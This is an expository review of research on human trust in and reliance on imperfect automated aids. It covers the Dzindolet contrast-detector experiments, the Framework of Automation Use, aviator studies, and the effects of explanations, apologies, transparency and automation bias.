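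To isolate the effect of the recommendation, the researchers compared cases that were otherwise alike. When both of the participant's answers were right, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 points and a right one raised it by 1.2. When both answers were wrong, the drop was 4.2 points and the gain was 1.6. A wrong recommendation therefore lowered trust roughly three times as much as a right one raised it.

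Ordinary updating can make a failure lower trust more than a success raises it, so the imbalance need not reflect a bias against the aid. If a student's opinion of the detector carries the same weight as having seen it succeed 93 times in 100, a failure lowers her estimate by 0.92 percentage points and a success raises it by only 0.07. If she expects the aid to be right with probability *p*, a failure changes her estimate *p*/(1 − *p*) times as much as a success does. That ratio is 4 when she expects the aid to be right 80 percent of the time and 9 when she expects 90 percent. Failures have to count for more because they are rarer. If a failure and a success changed her estimate equally, it would keep rising for any aid that was right more than half the time.

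A ratio of three therefore doesn't show that people gave failures too much weight. If anything, it is low for aids that were right 80 or 90 percent of the time. The comparison is imperfect because a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy. Ordinary updating would also produce a larger ratio for more reliable aids, but Yang and colleagues found that reliability did not significantly affect the size of the changes in trust.

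Better evidence of bias comes from cases where the aid did the same thing but trust changed by different amounts. When participants started with the right answer and the aid gave the wrong one, their trust fell 5.0 points if they switched to the aid's answer but 3.7 if they kept their own. The researchers call this outcome bias, because people judged equally bad advice by how things turned out. A correct recommendation also earned more trust when the participant's first answer had been wrong.

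The participants who kept their right answers were presumably surer of them, so the aid's errors should have been especially obvious to them. Yet those errors lowered trust the least. Feedback in this experiment revealed every error the aid made, so an error did not have to be obvious for participants to notice it. This is further evidence that obvious errors lower trust because people notice them.

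The final ratings are hard to reconcile with a strict perfect automation schema, the belief that any machine that errs must be broken. After 40 trials, average trust was 81.6 in the aid that was right 90 percent of the time, 73.8 in the 80 percent aid and 56.6 in the 70 percent aid. People who held that belief would not have rated an aid so highly after it failed about four times, or distinguished so clearly between three aids that had all failed.

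Trust can fall much more sharply when a failure follows a long run of successes. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) trained 88 engineering students to run a spacecraft's simulated life support system. An aid diagnosed faults, and the students could check each diagnosis against the system's readings before accepting it. They knew the aid was highly reliable but not perfect. One group's trust rose as the aid gave 20 correct diagnoses in a row, then dropped to slightly below its starting level after the aid made an error.

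Ordinary updating does not predict this drop. If a student started out as confident as someone who had seen the aid succeed 93 times in 100, then 20 more successes and one failure would bring the record to 113 in 121, a slight rise from 93% to 93.4%. However, the students gave their ratings just after the failure, when it was fresh in their minds, which may have exaggerated the drop.

Another group saw the aid fail at the start, give 20 correct diagnoses, and then fail again. Their trust fell sharply after the first failure and by less after the second. Researchers call the lasting influence of an initial failure the first failure effect, and *Learning From the Slips of Others* describes the first failure as an anchor for later dealings with the machine. Still, the students' trust partly recovered between the failures and dropped again after the second, so they had not taken the first error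 as complete proof that the aid was broken. The second drop may have been smaller because their trust was already lower and had less room to fall.

The early failure changed the students' behaviour less than their trust, and they still used the aid. Those who had seen it fail early checked 97.4 percent of the readings they needed to verify its correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0 percent among those who had not. In the whole sample, which included two groups that worked with the aid for a shorter time, two of the 44 students who had seen an early failure accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

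## Is distrust the reason people reject a better aid?

Visible mistakes lowered students' trust in the detector, and most students then refused to have their coupons depend on its answers. Distrust is the obvious explanation. Dzindolet and colleagues came close to saying this in their 2003 article, where they called trust an important factor in decisions to rely on automation. Their best evidence is that students who learned why the detector might err both trusted it more and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve the trust. This is what one would expect if trust leads to reliance, although learning why the detector might err might have raised reliance in some other way, for example by making students feel able to supervise it.

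More recent research on artificial intelligence found a similar pattern. In the experiments in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people could delegate decisions about grammar, travel and images to an AI. They were more likely to delegate when they believed more strongly that the AI would be correct. This link was weakest for images, where people already delegated a great deal.

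Lee and See concluded that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it, and factors other than trust could easily have influenced the payment choice.

### What the students wrote

In one of the payment experiments from the 1999 manuscript, 23 percent of participants explained not relying on the aid by writing that they did not trust it as much as they trusted themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues took this as a sign that trust matters. But the statement is a comparison, so a student who trusted the aid highly could honestly write it if she trusted herself even more.

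Other students had heard that they and the detector had made about the same number of errors. Of these, 71 percent justified choosing themselves by writing that the aid would earn them no more. This was true, but it was no reason to prefer their own answers either. The researchers suggested that choosing oneself provides an illusion of control, and cited the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on the illogical things people do to keep that illusion. The students, however, had written about coupons rather than control. They may have treated being paid for their own answers as the default and seen no reason to change it.

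A third reason was a feeling of obligation. Of 55 students with a human aid, 24 (43.64 percent) wrote that they ought to rely on themselves, compared with 9 of 54 (16.67 percent) with an automated aid. One explained that being paid for their own performance seemed more "fair". A student who thinks this way might refuse the detector even if she trusted it completely.

These percentages come from different groups, so we can't use them to rank the causes of disuse. The students also wrote their reasons after choosing, and some may have been justifying a choice they had made on impulse. The 23 percent could be too low, because a student could distrust the detector without mentioning it, or too high, if some students wrote about distrust only because it was an easy reason to give. Still, given these answers, distrust is unlikely to have been the only cause.

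### The Framework of Automation Use

In their 2001 report for the Army, Dzindolet and colleagues arranged the possible causes into a Framework of Automation Use. They treated a person and a machine as a small team and drew on research into why groups often achieve less than their members could. In that research, groups lose productivity through faulty thinking, social processes and weak motivation. Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that all three also affect how people use automation.

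The faulty thinking consists mostly of adopting a machine's answer to save effort, which leads to misuse. The payment experiments removed this influence by showing students the detector's judgement only after they had answered.

Disuse comes mainly from the social part of the framework, which centres on perceived utility, meaning how well the student thinks the detector performs compared with her. Her estimate of the detector depends on its actual performance and her bias toward automation, while her estimate of herself depends on her actual performance and her tendency to overrate it. She relies on the detector if she thinks it is better than she is.

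Suppose again that she made 40 errors and the detector made 20. She will refuse it if she knows it made 20 errors but thinks she made only 15. She will also refuse it if she knows she made 40 errors but counts all 52 of their disagreements as the detector's errors. She trusts the detector too little only in the second case. In the first, she judges the detector accurately but overestimates her own performance.

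If people decide this way, a more accurate aid will not increase reliance until they think it is better than they are. A student who believes she is right on 92 percent of slides should reject a detector she thinks is right on 75 percent, and also one she thinks is right on 90 percent. Dzindolet and colleagues used this idea to explain why people relied more on more reliable automation in experiments by Riley (1994) and by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000), but the students with the 90, 75 and 60 percent detectors did not. The explanation is reasonable, but it can fit either result unless researchers know what each participant believed about the aid's accuracy and their own.

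The researchers then added two reasons why a student might refuse an aid that she considers better. She may want control, or she may feel morally obliged to rely on herself.

The motivational part concerns effort and comes from a theory by the psychologist James Shepperd. People work hard in a group when they think that the group needs their effort, that its success will bring a reward, and that the reward is worth the effort. The effort seems less worthwhile when they are tired or bored, have other tasks to do, or find it a nuisance to switch between manual and automatic operation. People who are unwilling to make the effort leave the task to the machine instead of doing it themselves. Perceived utility also matters, because someone who thinks the machine is better may feel dispensable and stop trying.

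In this scheme, higher stakes should make people try harder and so rely less on the machine, which is why Dzindolet and colleagues thought that disuse might be a greater problem than misuse in combat. Yet they also predicted that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in the payment experiments. Both predictions could be right, since the payment choice required no effort and a larger reward would only have given people more reason to choose the better option. But a gunner has to make an effort and also has a strong reason to choose the better option, so it is unclear whether higher stakes would make him rely on the aid more or less.

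The evidence was stronger for some parts than for others. The effect of feedback and the simulated pasteurisation plant gave some support to the central comparison. The students' forecasts were evidence for the bias toward automation, and the flight simulation was evidence for the link with workload.

The researchers relied on general findings to argue that people overestimate their own ability, such as that people expect to finish more tasks in a given time than they can, and that negotiators are overconfident. Much of the evidence about effort came from studies of groups of people. Harkins and Petty (1982), for instance, asked participants to think of uses for a knife or for a detached doorknob. People in groups of nine produced fewer ideas than people working alone for the knife, but not for the doorknob, which was harder. The researchers were guessing that people would make less effort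 in the same way when working with a contrast detector.

The researchers acknowledged that control and moral obligation were also conjectural explanations. They based these on their interpretation of the students' written reasons. The payment experiments could not test the roles of reward and effort either, because neither varied.

### Misjudging the aid or knowingly refusing it

Perceived utility cannot easily explain why most students refused a far better detector even after hearing how many errors they and the detector had made. Either they did not believe the totals, or they believed them and chose their own answers anyway.

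Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, named these possibilities separately. In an appraisal error, a person misjudges which option is better. In an action error, which the researchers later called an intent error, the person knows which option is better but chooses the other. They also described recognition errors, in which people do not realise they have a choice. That cannot have happened in the payment experiments, because the experimenters presented both options.

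Appraisal and intent errors need different remedies, because feedback can correct a misjudgement but adds nothing for someone who already knows which option is better. In 2007, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce tried feedback against appraisal errors and scenario training against intent errors in a target-detection task.

"Error" is a slightly loaded word for a deliberate choice. In the earlier example, the student gives up 50 cents in expected coupons to be paid for her own work. If that is worth more than 50 cents to her, she has made no mistake by her own standards. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) describes a similar consideration in decisions about AI, where people may value doing an activity as well as getting the result. The word suits the gunner better, because other people bear the consequences if he insists on his own judgement.

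In 2009, Beck, McKinney, Dzindolet and Pierce tested whether people refuse machines partly because they feel that they are competing with them. They called this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. Some participants chose between their own performance on a target-detection task and a machine's, while others chose between another person's performance and the machine's. Before choosing, all of them learned how many errors each option had produced. Compared with those judging another person, participants judging themselves rejected the machine more often when it was better and chose it less often when it was worse.

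This experiment is stronger evidence than the written reasons, because the researchers changed whose performance was at stake while giving everyone the error totals. If participants had just been worse at judging themselves, they might have made more mistakes of both kinds. Instead they favoured their own answers, which hurt them when the machine was better and helped them when it was worse. The experiment does not completely rule out misjudgement, since people may accept an unflattering total more readily for a stranger than for themselves. It also cannot separate the wish to win from the wish for control or a sense of fairness, since all three would lead people to favour their own answers.

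In a thesis supervised by Beck, *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, Cornelius (2015) examined intent errors with a machine that was never wrong. Participants made simulated firing decisions like those of soldiers in combat. Some had no aid, while others could take the machine's advice. A correct decision earned zero, three or six credit points. People with the machine made fewer errors than those without it. They also answered faster than unaided participants when they made the right decision about using the machine, but slower when they made the wrong one. The delay suggests that at least some of the wrong decisions were not careless, although people also hesitate when they are confused.

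The number of credit points made no significant difference to anything Cornelius measured. This doesn't support the idea that rewards reduce disuse, or that they increase it by encouraging effort. But a few credit points are a weak incentive, so the result is limited evidence of what people would do if a wrong decision could kill someone.

### Army aviators

If people reject automation because they distrust it, those who report more trust should use it more. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a test of this at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory with 17 military aviators, who averaged about 2,190 flight hours. In each of four trials of about five minutes, the aviators did four simulated tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications.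 They could hand any of the tasks to automation, which was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent in the other two.

Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they rated their trust in the automation they had just used. The researchers recorded how long the aviators kept it on and whether they started it on their own or in response to a prompt, which appeared when their performance fell below a set level.

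Seventeen aviators each completed four trials, which gave them 68 opportunities in total to hand over each task to the automation. Aviators who were generally more trusting also gave the automation higher trust ratings after the trials. But neither measure of trust predicted whether they would start the automation themselves, whether they would follow a prompt, or how long they would leave it on. The kind of task mattered much more than trust did.

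| Task | Trials in which aviators started the automation themselves | Share of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| **Resource management** | 59 | 87% |
| **Tracking** | 51 | 75% |
| **Communications** | 25 | 37% |
| **System monitoring** | 24 | 35% |

Aviators were more likely to follow prompts when their workload was higher. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Task scores were about one point higher for each additional 10 percent of the time that the automation was on, although the aviators did not report a lower workload.

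Ranes and colleagues concluded that questionnaires about trust poorly predict what aviators will do. The warning is fair, but the study is too small to show that trust has no effect. In a sample of 17, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. The aviators were also much busier than the students viewing slides, and may have handed over tracking because they needed a free hand, whatever they thought of the automation. Even the difference between 70 and 90 percent reliability did not noticeably affect how much they used it.

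The researchers also stressed the importance of control, because total time in use was more strongly linked to starting the automation without a prompt than to following a prompt. Timing could also explain this link. Prompts appeared only after performance had dropped, so aviators who did not wait for one could start the automation earlier and have it on for longer. Aviators may also have started it themselves mainly on the tasks they least wanted to do by hand. The study did not give some aviators control and withhold it from others, so it cannot show that control itself made them keep the automation on.

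Trust was also a poor predictor of whose advice people took in an X-ray screening experiment by Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*. Participants received advice on each image from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and they often disregarded both. Among those who took advice, people who liked the automation better than the person shifted towards it during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither liking the automation more nor trusting it more was significantly related to whose advice they took. Trust might matter more when people choose between an aid and their own judgement, rather than between two advisers.

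### If trust returns but the wish for control remains

Suppose the student comes to trust the detector again and accepts that it made 20 errors while she made 40. If she had refused it only because she thought it made more errors than she did, she should now choose to be paid for its answers. If she had refused it to stay in control, she should keep refusing it even while reporting high trust.

She may also give up control for enough money. If each correct answer earned $20 instead of 50 cents, keeping her own answers would cost her an average of $20. A student who objects to being paid for a machine's work might still refuse the detector, because a larger unearned sum could seem even less fair to her. A student who cares only about whose performance is being tested should have no objection to the detector when the alternative is a stranger's answers.

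Restored trust could have different effects depending on who makes the final decision. In the payment choice, a student who relies on the detector lets its answers replace her own. In the aid-first procedure, she hears its judgement and then decides for herself, so she can follow a detector she trusts without giving up control. Many people seem to prefer this arrangement. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes a negotiation experiment in which 44 percent of participants preferred an AI that advised them and only 19 percent preferred one that acted for them, although the second kind produced the largest gains. Those who preferred the adviser often wrote that it left them in control. Once she trusted the detector again, a student like them might follow its advice on many slides but still choose to earn the coupons with her own answers.

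## Does explaining why the aid makes mistakes restore reliance?

Explaining why the detector might err restored students' reliance on it, but also raised their reliance on detectors that did not warrant it. In the third study of their 2003 article, Dzindolet and colleagues gave some students such an explanation. These students trusted and relied on the aid more than students who received no explanation, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

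The unwarranted trust matters as much as the restored trust. If an explanation persuades the student who made 40 errors in 200 slides to be paid for the answers of a detector that made 20, she gains 50 cents on average. If the detector made 60 errors, she loses 50 cents on average. Students who distrust every aid that errs are wrong about the superior aids and right about the inferior ones only by luck. The explanation reduced the disuse of superior aids but encouraged the misuse of inferior ones, so whether it helps overall depends on how often people are given superior aids. It did not improve trust calibration, because trust rose whether or not the aid was superior.

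### How an explanation could work

Students who learn that a program searching for contrasts can mistake a tree's shadow for a person may be less surprised when it reports a soldier who is plainly not there. They may attribute the mistake to a known limit of the program instead of deciding that it is broken. They may also learn to doubt it on slides with a lot of shadows.

There is some evidence that a warning softens people's reaction to a failure. In a 2010 experiment by M. K. Lee and colleagues, people who had heard in advance that a task was difficult for a robot judged the robot less harshly when it failed.

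If people believe that machines are either perfect or broken, explaining an error could both reduce the loss of trust and let later successes rebuild it. The student described earlier gives the detector an 86 percent chance of being perfect and otherwise expects it to be right only half the time. After one error, no number of later successes can change her mind, because she thinks a working detector never errs.

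Now suppose she learns about the shadows and takes this to mean that a working detector errs on about 5 percent of slides. An error still lowers her expectation from 89 to 67 percent, but the explanation allows it to recover, rising to about 95 percent if she then sees the detector get ten slides in a row right.

Explaining why the aid makes mistakes may also lead people to excuse too many of them. An explanation that gives a cause but no error rate applies equally to a detector that errs on 20 slides and one that errs on 80. A student who blames shadows for each mistake may never ask whether there are too many. This would account for the unwarranted trust.

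Knowing when to doubt the detector would be more useful. Suppose that 50 of the 200 slides contain human-shaped shadows, and that the detector errs on 15 of these but on only 5 of the other 150. The student errs on one slide in five, with or without shadows, so she makes 40 errors alone. If she follows the detector on every slide, she makes 20. If she follows it only on the slides without shadows, she makes 15, of which 10 are her own. But knowing that shadows cause the detector's errors is not quite enough for her to choose this strategy, because she also needs to know whether it errs more often than she does on those slides. If it had erred on only 8 of the 50, she would have done better to follow it there too, since she errs on 10.

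Dzindolet and colleagues measured trust and reliance, which come at the end of this process. Their result could mean that errors became less surprising or that students attributed them to a known limit. Students may also simply have felt reassured that someone understood the program. Comparing a true explanation with an equally plausible false one would help show whether students used the explanation's content.

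The unwarranted trust suggests that the explanation did not help students tell good aids from bad ones. They might still have learned which of the detector's answers to trust, but the payment choice doesn't measure this, because a student who chose the detector's answers had to accept all of them, including those on slides with shadows.

### Four different messages

Researchers use "explanation" and "transparency" for messages with quite different content. For the soldier-detection task, they might look like this.

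| Message | Invented example | What the student could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Why the aid errs in general** | It can mistake a shadow for a person. | Excuse an error, or expect one |
| **How often it errs** | It is wrong on about one slide in ten. | Compare it with herself |
| **Why it gave this answer** | It found a human outline beside the tree on the left. | Check the answer, if she can still see the slide |
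| **An apology after a failure** | That answer was wrong. Sorry. | Learn that the error has been recognised |

An experiment on one of these types of message is weak evidence about the others. Someone may find an apology pleasant and still not know whether to accept the aid's next answer. Real messages also combine these types, as when a robot apologises and explains why it failed.

### Why the aid errs in general

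The closest later test of the 2003 result found almost no benefit. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2020) asked 120 psychology students to search X-ray images of cabin bags for guns and knives. An automated system either drew a red frame around a suspicious object or reported that there was no target. It was right 72 percent of the time for some students and 91 percent for others. All the students read that the system might sometimes be wrong. Half also read that it could mistake a harmless object for a prohibited one because the two looked alike.

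This explanation made no significant difference to students' trust, how often they followed the system or how well they detected weapons, but it slowed them down. When a bag contained a weapon, they took an average of 1.59 seconds to respond with the explanation and 1.37 seconds without it. When a bag contained no weapon, students with the less reliable system took about a second longer if they had read the explanation. The researchers think it made students more cautious by reminding them that the system could fail. Its one benefit was that students reported a lower workload if they had the less reliable system and its false alarms were for things that looked nothing like weapons.

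The lack of an effect on trust ratings is weak evidence, because students also rated the two systems similarly despite a gap of 19 percentage points in reliability. Ratings that did not reflect that gap might not have reflected the effect of a short explanation either. Students' behaviour is more informative because it did vary with the quality of the system. They accepted 82 percent of the better system's reports of a target and 67 percent of the worse system's, but the explanation had no measurable effect on their behaviour.

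Students who knew why the system failed underestimated its accuracy about as much as the others did. On average, students thought that the system that was right 91 percent of the time had been right about 71 percent of the time, and that the 72 percent system had been right about 62 percent of the time.

The experiment also gives some evidence on whether people can use an explanation to decide when to doubt an aid. Half of the students saw false alarms on objects that resembled weapons, such as the support of a roller, and the other half saw them on objects that did not, such as a plastic box. The explanation warned about lookalikes, so it was accurate for the first group's false alarms and misleading for the second's. The first group detected weapons less well, so the warning should have helped them, but it produced no significant improvement. With only about 30 students in each combination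 of conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that their explanation may have been too short and lacked interactive examples. They also note that the students in the 2003 study received feedback on performance, which may have strengthened the effect of the explanation. This is plausible, since people can learn from feedback that the errors are few as well as understandable. But students should also have learned from feedback which aids were poor, and those who had the explanation trusted the poor aids more too.

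### How often the aid errs

People can compare the aid's accuracy with their own if they know its error rate, but not if they know only why it makes mistakes. Even this comparison doesn't always restore reliance. Most students who were told how many errors they and the aid had made still chose not to rely on the aid, although it had made fewer.

How an aid's reliability is worded may also matter. Chavaillaz and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Lacson, Wiegmann and Madhavan in which some people read that a system was correct about 80 percent of the time and others read the equivalent statement that it failed 20 percent of the time. Perhaps surprisingly, people who read the positive version were less willing to accept the system's judgement that no target was there. The wording changed neither their performance nor their willingness to accept its reports of a target.

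A designer can also show how certain the aid is of each answer, which the contrast detector's display did not do. This could help people judge which answers to rely on, as well as which aids. In a 2013 driving experiment by Helldin and colleagues, drivers who were shown an automated car's uncertainty spent more time on other tasks but took over faster when needed. They seem to have relied on the car more when it was dependable and less when it was not, which a general rise in trust would not produce.

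*Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025), a doctoral thesis written as part of research for the Dutch Ministry of Defence, reports a test of such messages in simulated military missions. In two online studies, 64 civilians and 65 members of the armed forces watched videos of house searches from the viewpoint of someone walking through the building. A drone gave advice, and halfway through each search it failed to warn of a hazard. Each person watched one search in which the drone's messages included a percentage of certainty and one in which they did not.

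Both civilians and military participants trusted the drone more when it stated its certainty. Among the civilians, trust also fell less after wrong advice if that advice had come with a percentage. This protective effect did not appear in the military study. Kox concludes that designers should consider the culture of the people who will use a system. This is sensible, but an effect that is significant in one sample and not in another does not show that the two groups differ. With about 65 people in each, chance could produce such a pattern. The groups also differed in more than culture, since the military participants were all men and slightly older on average.

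These studies measured trust, so they do not show that people would have been better at judging when to follow the drone's advice. A stated certainty helps people decide only if it is accurate. If the drone is right only 60 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent certainty, its messages will encourage people to rely on it too much.

### Apologies after a failure

In the same two studies, half of the participants received an apology after the drone's mistake, which expressed regret and explained the failure. Civilians who received the apology recovered more trust than those who did not, but the military study found no such benefit. Because every apology contained both parts, the result does not show whether the civilians responded to the regret or to the explanation.

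An earlier experiment in Kox's thesis separated the effect of an apology from that of an explanation. In a game like a first-person shooter, 66 people, mostly students, had to return to base with a robot that scouted for enemies. They were short of ammunition and had to avoid a fight. The robot's first warning was correct. It then reported no enemies and advised them to move forward, and they ran into an enemy. Everyone heard the robot admit that its advice had been wrong. One group also heard an apology ("I am really sorry"), a second heard an explanation (the robot had misclassified the enemy because he carried an ally's weapon), a third heard both, and a fourth heard neither.

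Average trust on a seven-point scale was 5.06 before the failure, 4.01 after it and 4.44 after the robot's message and its next piece of advice, so people regained about two fifths of the lost trust. Kox concludes that expressing regret was crucial. The rise was clearest among people who heard both regret and an explanation. It was borderline for regret alone (*p* = 0.056) and could easily have been due to chance for the explanation alone (*p* = 0.14) or the bare admission (*p* = 0.20).

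This evidence for apologies is weaker than it first appears, because each group had only 14 to 18 people and the groups already differed before they heard the messages. People who were about to hear both regret and an explanation had lost more trust than those who were about to hear only one, so they had more room to recover. People who give unusually low ratings also tend to give higher ones next time anyway. Kox acknowledges the problem and notes that the group that heard neither regret nor an explanation ended up trusting the robot more than the group that heard both.

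Neither an expression of regret nor an explanation from the robot significantly changed how willing people said they were to follow its next piece of advice, which was correct. After the robot's message, they rated their willingness at 4.43 out of 7, down from 6.09 for the second piece of advice before they learned it was wrong. At the start, people who trusted the robot more were also more willing to follow its advice, with a correlation of 0.51. But whatever trust the apologies restored was apparently too little, or of the wrong kind, to bring back their willingness.

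An explanation can also draw attention to a weakness. After the experiment, some participants told the researchers that learning the cause of the mistake had made them more comfortable. Others became suspicious, because a robot that could make a mistake when an enemy carried an ally's weapon seemed to be near the limit of its abilities. Both reactions are reasonable, because the explanation did not include how often this happened. If it was rare, the mistake reveals little about the robot's usual performance, but if it was a common trick, the robot will make the same mistake again.

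The content of the explanation also affects which parts of trust recover. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), people followed a human or robotic partner on a simulated mission and ran into a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had deliberately taken the fastest route despite the risk. People's views of the partner's ability recovered after either explanation, but their views of its concern for them and its principles recovered only when it said it had failed to detect the threat. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

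People have good reason to stay wary of a partner if they know it can detect danger but chose to expose them to it. The contrast detector could not make such a choice, so an explanation of its errors concerned only its ability. If a machine balances one person's safety against the speed of a mission, an honest explanation of its errors may justify trusting it less.

### Reasons for a particular answer

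Giving a reason for a particular answer might help people decide whether to accept it. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested this with a simplified naval display in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*. Each of 128 participants, recruited online, moved a ship around a screen and watched how six other ships responded. One of the six was hostile, and it either hunted the participant's ship by gradually approaching it or shadowed it by copying its moves. Participants had to identify the hostile ship and say whether it was hunting or shadowing. In earlier experiments, people without an aid had done this correctly about half of the time, while guessing would be correct 8 percent of the time.

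An automated aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile. It was imperfect but much more accurate than an unaided person. After every move, half of the participants also saw a statement explaining why the aid had highlighted that ship, based on the ship's recent movements. The researchers expected the statement to help people calibrate their trust and so perform better.

The aid made people faster and more accurate, but they still performed worse than they could have. The statement of reasons had only "limited impacts on all aspects of performance", perhaps because people were too busy to use it. Patton and colleagues had pointed out beforehand that written explanations compete with the task for attention, and these participants were already trying to remember the movements of six ships. To check a claim that a ship had been copying their moves, they would have needed to recall those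 moves, and anyone who could do that easily would have had little need for the aid.

Whether an explanation helps also depends on the kind of error the aid makes. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments on this. Participants were supposed to close a school if more than six inches of snow would fall, and they used an automated forecast to decide. The forecast was 70 or 90 percent reliable, and some participants also saw the raw data behind it.

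In the experiment with 208 participants, the forecasts were wrong because weather is hard to predict. The raw data agreed with the forecasts even when they were wrong, so nobody could have used the data to catch the errors. In the experiment with 163 participants, the forecasts were wrong because the algorithm miscalculated, and the raw data could reveal this. For example, if the forecast was eight inches of snow and only three fell, the data in the first experiment would also have indicated about eight inches. In the second, the data might have indicated three, and a careful participant could have kept the school open.

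Participants reported high trust in the forecasts whether or not they saw the raw data. They trusted the more reliable forecast more, relied on it more and made better decisions with it. The raw data may have helped most when the forecast was less reliable, but Short describes these results only as trends. Participants also tended to rely on the highly reliable forecast less than they should have.

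That last finding is relevant to the soldier-detection experiments. Most people already know why weather forecasts fail, so they hardly need an explanation to forgive an error. They trusted these forecasts but still relied too little on the best ones. Knowing why a machine makes mistakes may therefore preserve people's trust in it without getting them to rely on it enough.

### Do explanations make people follow wrong answers?

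The 2003 result raises the worry that explanations make any machine more persuasive. An automated system can give reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and people may accept the answer because it comes with reasons.

*Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*, an article from the Psychonomic Society, describes some evidence for this from systems that help people detect cancer. People using a transparent system missed as many cancers as people using a non-transparent one. But when the system was only 33 or 66 percent accurate, people using the transparent version raised more false alarms. They may have accepted the system's false alarms more often, or they may have become more willing to report cancer on slight evidence of their own. The total number of false alarms does not distinguish between these explanations.

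Research on transparency as a whole is more favourable. Short cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency increased trust by a standardised effect of 0.81 and reliance by 0.45, and reduced errors by 0.99. Reliance rose more when the automation failed (0.92) than in routine operation (0.22). Errors also fell during failures, by 0.44, which is hard to explain if the added reliance meant that people were following wrong advice. The reliance and error estimates for failures may come from different experiments, or some experiments may have counted something other than accepting a wrong answer as reliance.

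A few experiments varied both reliability and transparency, so they can show whether extra information makes trust better match an aid's quality. Their results disagree. Short reports that Gegoff and colleagues (2024) gave people advice on missions with uncrewed vehicles, and that the advice was right either 65 or 90 percent of the time. Low reliability damaged trust less when transparency was higher. Short and colleagues found something similar in unpublished work, in which transparency weakened the link between an aid's reliability and people's trust and reliance. Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017) found the opposite in a simulated coffee factory, where transparency made trust depend more on reliability. Two experiments, by Hussein and colleagues and by Wright and colleagues (both 2020), found neither effect.

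In Gegoff and colleagues' study, transparency protected trust in the worse aid, which resembles the unwarranted trust in 2003. But with the extra information, people also made more accurate decisions and were less likely to reject the worse aid when they should have used it. An aid that is right 65 percent of the time can be useful to someone who can tell when it is wrong, so higher trust in a poor aid doesn't have to lead to misuse if people can judge each answer separately. Higher trust is more dangerous when they have to accept or reject the aid as a whole, as in the payment choice.

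An explanation is therefore most likely to improve reliance when people can check it without redoing the whole task, and when wrong answers tend to fail the check. People could have caught Short's miscalculated forecasts this way, but not the forecasts that failed because of the weather. In the hostile-ship task, people could check an explanation, but doing so required the same difficult memory work as the task itself. Checking was even harder for the student looking for soldiers, because each slide disappeared almost at once. If she read that the detector had found a human outline beside a tree, she could not look again to see whether it was a shadow. The explanation would sound equally good whether the detector was right or wrong. It might restore her confidence in the detector, but she would still need to know its error rate and her own to decide whether to rely on it.

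## Why did the same task also produce too much reliance?

Most students rejected the detector when they had to choose whose answers would earn their coupons. Other students saw its judgement before they answered each slide, and the researchers reported that these students relied on it too much and made mistakes as a result.

### Errors in the aid-first experiments

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, students used detectors that were right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. They made errors on 27 percent of the slides where the detector was wrong and 13 percent of the slides where it was right. The researchers counted the first kind of error as misuse, because the student might have avoided it by ignoring the detector, and the second as disuse, because following the detector would have prevented it. The misuse rate was about twice the disuse rate at all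 three levels of accuracy.

The reported statistics imply that about 68 of the 91 students had a detector, or roughly 23 for each level of accuracy. With groups that small, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect of accuracy.

In a 2002 experiment with the aid-first procedure, participants' error rates were 37 percent when the aid was wrong and 15 percent when it was right. Participants without an aid did better than those with one. This second result is more worrying because it does not depend on how anyone classifies the errors.

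Dzindolet and colleagues calculated the error rates in the 2001 experiment from the area under a curve used in signal detection theory. A rate of 13 percent means that if we picked one slide with a soldier and one without, the student's responses would rank the one without as more likely to contain a soldier 13 percent of the time. Under the usual assumptions, the shares of wrong yes-or-no answers would be about 21 and 33 percent, higher than the calculated rates of 13 and 27 percent. For simplicity, the calculations below treat 13 and 27 percent as the shares of slides judged wrongly. The higher figures lead to the same conclusions about the best and worst detectors.

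### Automation bias

Dzindolet and colleagues attributed the misuse to *automation bias*, a term that the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined in 1996. It means using a machine's output as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. This differs from the "bias toward automation" in the students' forecasts, which was their expectation that machines would do better than people. Someone can use a machine's output as a shortcut without thinking highly of it, and the researchers expected people to use advice from a person in the same way.

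In the extreme case, people adopt the machine's answer at once, but perhaps more often they just give it too much weight. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) found that many pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who had not seen the plan. Dzindolet and colleagues also describe the 1995 crash of an airliner near Cali, Colombia. The crew typed part of a navigation beacon's code into the flight computer and selected the first beacon on the list. That beacon was at Bogotá, behind them, and the aircraft turned towards it and hit a mountain.

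On this account, a student who sees the detector's "absent" before answering can simply adopt it, so she has little reason to think harder about what she saw when she is unsure. If she answers first, she has already done that thinking, and any difference between her answer and the detector's draws her attention to its mistakes.

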